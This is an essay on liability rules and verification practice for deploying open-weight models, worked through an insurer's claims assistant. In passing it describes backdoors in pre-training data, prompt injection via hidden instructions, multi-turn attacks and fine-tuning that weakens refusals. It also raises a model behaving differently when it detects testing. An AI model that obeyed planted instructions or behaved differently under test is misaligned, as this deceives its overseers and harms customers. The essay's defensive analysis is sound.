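Because faults in complicated products are hard to prove, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one seems likely but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, and makers of defective components can be liable too. The supplier could therefore face a claim over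 its assistant even if the fault came from the base model. A record of the faults already in that model would help the supplier pass on the cost.

The directive would do almost nothing for the insurer, though. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of private data. It doesn't cover the financial loss of a policyholder whose valid flood claim was refused, so the policyholder would have to rely on the insurance policy instead. The directive matters much more to a hospital, where a wrong answer from a model can injure a patient.

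The exemption for open-source software protects only people who develop or supply free software outside any commercial activity. A supplier that builds such software into a product it sells remains liable for defects in that software.

### American proposals and the White House accord

Recent American measures deal mainly with developers and the people who check them. Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. This would have encouraged developers to accept outside checks, but it could have left deployers worse off, because an injured person would have had more reason to sue the company that used the model instead.

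AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would help deployers more directly. It proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. An insurer with no machine-learning staff can't easily judge an auditor's competence, but a public register with a record of complaints would at least help it avoid the worst auditors.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Customers may benefit from better-run developers if the companies keep to it. The accord gives an insurer no right to see what an auditor finds, and it does not cover a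 supplier that fine-tunes a model or a host that compresses it.

### Where the duties should fall

One argument for regulating developers is that they can do things no one else can, because they have the training data, the staff and the version of the model without safeguards. There are also few enough of them for a regulator to know them all. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describe several ways developers could also reduce the risk from later changes to their models. A developer could vet customers before letting them fine-tune a model, monitor what they train it on, or require extra checks when fine-tuning uses more than, say, a tenth of the computing used to train the original model.

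Most of those measures work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Even then, a developer can't predict every change that customers might make. A developer held legally responsible for all those changes might forbid fine-tuning, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring use.

Regulating the companies that modify models would let an authority act directly against whichever company caused a problem. Those companies also know what they are building. But there are many of them, and they are often small. Williams and colleagues worry that they may lack the access and information needed to find the risks. There might be too few experts to do the required safety work well for all of them. Heavy legal duties could also drive start-ups out of the market and leave it to the large developers.

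A government could also add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law, under which anyone who carelessly causes harm may have to pay for it. This avoids regulating harmless work, and courts can deal with risks that nobody foresaw. But an injured person has to discover the harm and prove who caused it, and few policyholders could do either.

Williams and colleagues favour introducing a combination of measures in stages. Governments would issue guidance for everyone now, and any rules for developers would require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would then watch for harm from modified models, and regulate the companies that modify them only where those companies could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

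The order seems sensible for catastrophic risks, where a few powerful models matter most. It is less convincing for less visible faults. A government that waits for evidence of harm from modified models will notice an abusive chatbot long before a claims assistant that refuses one valid claim in thirty. One criterion that Williams and colleagues suggest for regulating a company, whether it altered safeguards "intentionally or knowingly", might also discourage companies from testing models before and after modifying them. A supplier that accidentally weakened its model's refusals could truthfully say that it didn't know if it had never tested them.

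Their proposals also cover companies that modify models, but not those that use them unchanged, so they would apply to the insurer's supplier but not to the insurer.

### How a weak rule could backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how putting some duty on the company closest to the use could make a product less safe.

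In their simplest version, a developer first brings a product to safety level *s₀*. A specialist, such as the insurer's supplier, then raises it to *s₁*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so small improvements are cheap and large ones expensive. With an equal split and the simplest numbers, the profits are

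developer: *s₁*/2 − *s₀*²

specialist: *s₁*/2 − (*s₁* − *s₀*)²

With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the existing level, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. The developer therefore stops spending on safety, and the specialist does all the safety work.

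The table uses their formulas and keeps the split equal throughout.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

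With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. When both companies face a suitable minimum, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation.

The developer and the specialist could not agree to this informally, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device, because it assures each company that the other will do its share. An enforceable contract might do the same, provided somebody could measure whether the specialist had kept its promise.

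Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful rules widens as the developer's share grows. They also found the effect in simulations in which companies choose performance as well as safety. But the work is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It also relies on the strong assumptions that the developer moves first and knows what the rule will be, that the regulator catches every breach, and that one number describes safety.

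The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. That is roughly true of misread flood exclusions, which the supplier can find using old claims and correct with further training, but the supplier might never find a backdoor planted in the pre-training data, however much it spent. A rule that made the supplier liable for such a fault might only lead it to buy insurance or leave the market.

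A developer with thousands of customers is also unlikely to abandon its safety work because one industry has a new rule. Laufer and colleagues partly address this with an example of one developer and three specialists, in which a rule on the specialists made two of the three products less safe. But the rule applied to all three specialists, so the example doesn't show what would happen if it applied only to insurance companies.

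The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models are already in force, but those for high-risk systems are more than a year away, so the model's warning does not currently apply to the EU. In the example with three specialists, regulating only the developer made all three products slightly safer.

The result is most relevant to the supplier that pays for Astra, because OpenAI earns money whenever customers use the claims assistant. The supplier that downloaded its base model for free pays the developer nothing. In the theoretical model, a developer with no share of the revenue would do no safety work even without regulation. But OpenAI tested gpt-oss against deliberate misuse before giving it away, so developers of free models must have other reasons for safety work, such as their reputation. A rule on the insurer's supplier would probably not change those reasons much.

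## What a deployer can reasonably be asked to verify

The law makes few deployers check a model before they use it, so most have to set their own standard. Three sets of published guidance could help:

- The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, wrote for large organisations and government.
- The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) addresses executives, security staff and AI engineers.
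- Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced their paper for Microsoft in October 2026, and Help Net Security quotes its main rule, to "establish provenance before behavior".

### Where the guidance agrees and differs

| | Australian Signals Directorate | Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft and NVIDIA |
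|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Choose a trusted source and a safe file format, compare hashes or signatures, test the model | Sign and verify stored models, fix the version of every dependency, include attacks in the tests | Check the signature, then test; record a missing signature as an open risk |
| After launch | Compare the live model with expected or past results | Look for unusual requests to files or networks | Watch for new variants, changed repositories, new kinds of misuse and new vulnerabilities |

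All three recommend checking that a model file is the one its publisher released, and all three expect monitoring to continue after launch.

The Australian Signals Directorate calls using trusted and reputable providers a simple yet effective way to reduce risk. It adds that this doesn't eliminate all risk and that readers should treat everything from the web as untrusted. A provider's good reputation is therefore a reason to shortlist its model, but the deployer should still check it.

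Guidance conflicts more sharply on whether to alter a model before use. The Australian guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning it, because this can disrupt malware hidden in the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections. Both can be right, since a change that disrupts hidden malware may also weaken the model's refusals. Altering the model also means that the file no longer matches the publisher's signature. A deployer that follows the Australian advice should therefore check the signature first and test the model again afterwards.

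It makes sense for anyone who holds the model file to check its provenance before testing its behaviour. The provenance check takes about a minute, while behavioural tests can take weeks, and their results are of little use if nobody knows which file produced them. But this only determines which check comes first, and the insurer can't follow that order directly because the host has the file.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also benefit when companies feel able to run open-weight models. Microsoft offers several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on its platform. Both companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A commentary in Tech Policy Press says the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of an NVIDIA-led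 campaign. If no government reviews these models before release, more of the checking falls to the companies that deploy them. NVIDIA already signs models in its catalogue, so a rule that starts with signatures favours that catalogue over hubs where few publishers sign.

A deployer would be worse off ignoring this advice, but these points are a reason to ask which of the recommended checks a developer could have done once for everyone.

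### What a clean test can support

Suppose the insurer sends 200,000 claims letters a year. It has the assistant draft letters for *n* old claims, and staff find no faults. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the insurer can rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

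(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests | Faults found | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Faulty letters in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | About 320 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 20 |

These are upper limits, and the real number of faulty letters may be far lower. But even after 3,000 clean tests, 200 customers a year could still get a faulty letter.

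The insurer also can't improve its result by repeating the same test. If staff find one fault and the supplier corrects it, the 0.1 per cent limit doesn't apply even if staff find no faults when they rerun the same 3,000 claims, because the supplier has adjusted the assistant to those claims. The insurer needs to test the corrected assistant on new claims.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

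The calculation assumes that each test is independent and that the tests resemble the real work. Neither is likely to be quite true.

Testers often enlarge a small set of tests by rewording them. If the 3,000 tests are ten versions of each of 300 claims, and the assistant nearly always treats the ten versions alike, the insurer learns little more than it would from 300 tests. The limit is then close to 1 per cent, or 2,000 letters.

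The mix of claims also changes. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test claims, or 2 per cent, concern floods. If all 60 pass, the insurer knows only that the failure rate on flood claims is below about 5 per cent. In an ordinary year, 2 per cent of the letters is 4,000, so up to 200 could be faulty. After a very wet winter, flood claims might make up 20 per cent of the letters, and the same failure rate would produce up to 2,000 faulty ones without any change to the model. The insurer can prepare for this by including far more flood claims in the test than their usual share. If 600 flood claims all pass, the upper limit on their failure rate falls to 0.5 per cent.

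Longer conversations can produce failures that single questions don't. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of eight open-weight models, found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks. A test in which the assistant answers one request per claim is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a handler argues with it for ten minutes. Attackers also deliberately choose unusual inputs, so a random sample of old claims won't represent what a fraudster will send.

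The people marking the letters may also miss faults. If they notice only four in five, the limit after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent, or 250 letters. It would be worth planting a few faulty letters to see how many they catch.

### Monitoring, permissions and a way back

Acceptance testing estimates how a model will behave, and monitoring checks that estimate against actual use. The insurer needs to run the same fixed set of claims every week to detect changes to the model or its settings. This wouldn't reveal faults in kinds of claim that the set doesn't contain, so staff should also review a random sample of real cases.

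That sample can be fairly small if the fault is common. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends refusing one flood claim in thirty. If an experienced handler decides 90 random flood claims without seeing its recommendations, and compares the decisions afterwards, the chance that the sample includes at least one such error is

1 − (29/30)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.95

At ten minutes a claim, this takes 15 hours.

Monitoring can cover actions as well as text. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which software functions a model normally calls, so that an unexpected attempt to open a file or a network connection can be detected. The claims assistant normally reads one claim and some policy documents, so an attempt to open another customer's file should raise an alarm. The supplier or the host would probably have to set up this monitoring.

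An assistant that isn't permitted to send letters, make payments or open unrelated records can do less damage, even when nobody knows whether the fault is a backdoor, a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake. UK AISI notes that safeguards around an open-weight model are trivial to disable, but can still protect against accidental harm. The supplier here has no reason to disable them. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* also argues that safety depends on permissions, guardrails and logs as well as on the model.

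Human approval is probably the weakest of these limits. It would cut 200 faulty letters to 20 if handlers caught nine in ten. But at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, they would read an average of 999 good letters for each faulty one, and few people could stay attentive for that long. If handlers decided a random one in twenty claims before seeing the recommendation, they would stay in practice and also supply the monitoring sample.

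The insurer also needs to be able to return to the old version. Microsoft and NVIDIA want input filters and access limits that a company can change quickly, because retraining a model may lag behind new threats. Returning to an earlier version is also quick, but the supplier must have kept all of it, including the standing instructions, chat template and settings. Restoring only the weights could produce a system that nobody has tested.

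Returning to an earlier model version is easiest for a company that holds the model file. *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, notes that a provider's update can force a company to repeat hundreds of its own tests. If the company uses a model through an API, the old version may no longer exist, and people may have to take over the work again. Neither option recalls letters already sent, so the insurer should log which model version wrote each one and reopen the affected claims.

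### The insurer's decision

The insurer should start by deciding what the assistant may do, because this determines how good the evidence has to be. Suppose the assistant may recommend decisions and draft letters, but a handler decides every claim.

The insurer tests accuracy itself, because only it has the old claims and the staff who know the right answers. It also tests for unequal treatment by copying several hundred claims and changing only the customer's name or postcode. If 300 pairs show no difference in the recommendations, the upper limit on the rate of differences is again about 1 per cent. Neither test requires a machine-learning expert. The insurer also checks the permissions by asking the assistant to open a record it shouldn't be able to reach.

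The deployer needs its supplier to provide the base model's name and hash, a signed record of the version shipped, refusal results from before and after fine-tuning, and notice of changes. Cisco (2026) suggests that buyers require a model bill of materials and combine it with "proportionate technical verification". Here that might mean paying a third party once to compare the supplier's weights with the named base model. The Australian Signals Directorate also offers questions that a buyer can copy into an email, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?", which a supplier can't answer just by naming the developer.

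The insurer can't test what the model would do without its safeguards or search the pre-training data for poison, so it has to rely on the developer or an auditor for both. It can only ask whether somebody qualified has done these checks, on which version and with what access. For many open-weight models, nobody has published such tests. In that case, the insurer could ask the supplier to use a better-tested base model, or accept the uncertainty and limit the model's permissions.

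No available test can show that the weights contain no backdoor, that the training records are complete, or that the model behaves the same whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors list 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models and note that there is little research on safety tools made for them. A supplier's contractual guarantee of "no hidden behaviour" may help the insurer recover money later, but it isn't evidence that the model has none.

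If the assistant passes its tests and the supplier answers the questions, the insurer could reasonably start with one office and a few thousand claims. If the supplier won't name the base model, I expect most careful insurers would rightly buy something else.

### A drafting tool and a small firm

The same insurer might let staff tidy their meeting notes with a small open-weight model that its engineers downloaded. A four-person lettings agency might use a product built on an API model to draft about 2,000 emails a year to tenants. Both uses need much less checking than the claims assistant, but in different areas.

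| | Internal drafting tool | Lettings agency |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and file | Follow a link from the developer's website, choose a safe format, check the hash or signature | Ask which model and version the product uses |
| Own tests | 30 old documents | 100 old emails, including some about repairs and deposits |
| Taken from others | Model card | System card and any shared test results |
| Limits | No access to customers' records or the internet | A person sends every email; the product can't make payments |
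| After launch | Staff report bad drafts | The same 20 prompts once a month |

Thirty clean documents only show that the drafting tool's failure rate is below about 10 per cent. This is good enough, because the person who attended the meeting reads the notes and can correct a mistake in a minute. Lower stakes reduce the need for behaviour tests, but the tool's file still deserves nearly as much care as the claims assistant's. A malicious file can steal passwords whatever the model is for, and the fake Privacy Filter imitated a modest tool that few people would think to audit.

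The insurer should also record what it approved the drafting tool for. If somebody starts using the tool for letters to customers, 30 tests are no longer enough. The insurer may have little recourse if such a letter is wrong. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that self-hosted models may come without any indemnity for inaccurate or discriminatory outputs.

The lettings agency never receives a model file, so it can't verify the model's origin. It can read the provider's documents and spend a day testing the model on its own emails. If a hundred tests turn up no faults, the fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or 60 emails a year, which is too many to send unread. It is reasonable to expect somebody at the agency to read an email about a tenant's deposit before it goes out, but not to investigate where the model came from.

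### What checking costs

Published figures for the cost of checking a model are scarce, so this example uses invented ones. If marking one test letter takes ten minutes and staff time costs £30 an hour, 3,000 tests cost £15,000 and 300 cost £1,500. The insurer can easily afford the larger test, but the lettings agency can't.

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A company that saves that much can reasonably be expected to afford a signature check. But savings grow with use, while much of the cost of testing is fixed, so the objection that small firms can't afford testing is a good one.

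The arithmetic helps them only in part. If a firm sends *N* letters a year and will tolerate up to *F* faulty ones, it needs about

*n* = 3*N* / *F*

clean tests. The insurer needs 3,000 to keep 200,000 letters to at most 200 faults. A firm that sends 2,000 letters and tolerates 20 faults needs only 300. However, each of its customers then faces up to a 1 per cent chance of a faulty letter, ten times the insurer's limit, and they have done nothing to deserve the worse odds. A small firm that can't afford more tests should make up the difference by having people read the letters, which is cheaper at low volumes.

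Another complaint is that these checks will become a form-filling exercise. Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance sorts risks into 30 types, and a purchasing department could write "supplier confirms" beside every one without anyone looking at a flood claim. Staff could also record missing signatures as open risks without thinking, because so many models lack one. The insurer should know which answer to each item on its list would stop the purchase. If no answer would, staff could spend the time marking more test letters instead.

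### Testing once for everybody

Because testing costs money, thousands of buyers mostly shouldn't each test the same model for the same general faults, provided that somebody competent tests it and publishes the results.

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks. They noted that no mechanism ensured that major models faced such tests, and cited a review which found that only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks had been used to evaluate the best models. Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* describes a later leaderboard, which the company contributed to, that grades public models in six categories. One category is reputation, so a buyer who uses the leaderboard to avoid relying on a developer's name is still partly relying on it.

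Two larger efforts appeared in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models.

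The differences between models are large enough to affect a purchase. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. A genuine signature on the Nemotron model would not protect against a repair invoice containing a hidden instruction. An insurer could find these rates on a public page in five minutes, but would struggle to measure them itself.

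Developers can train on public test questions, which would inflate their scores. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this, so outsiders can't repeat the tests and have to trust Gray Swan. The testers also have ties to the companies they rank. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the Artificial Analysis index incorporates NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks, and Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and the poor result for NVIDIA's own model is some evidence that it does.

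Shared results can help the insurer choose between base models, but they can't help it judge its supplier's fine-tuned version. This may be the best argument for establishing provenance first, because a deployer can't safely rely on other people's results unless it can show which model it runs.

Insurers could also pool their own test results. If 20 of them used the same version of an assistant, and each tested 1,500 different claims without finding a fault, they would have 30,000 clean tests between them. The limit would fall to 0.01 per cent, or 20 letters in 200,000, and each insurer would spend half as much as it would testing 3,000 claims alone. Their policies would have to be similar enough that testing the assistant on one insurer's flood exclusion gave evidence of how it would handle another's. A trade body would also have to keep some of the test claims secret from suppliers, and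 persuade competitors to admit to one another when the assistant got a claim wrong.
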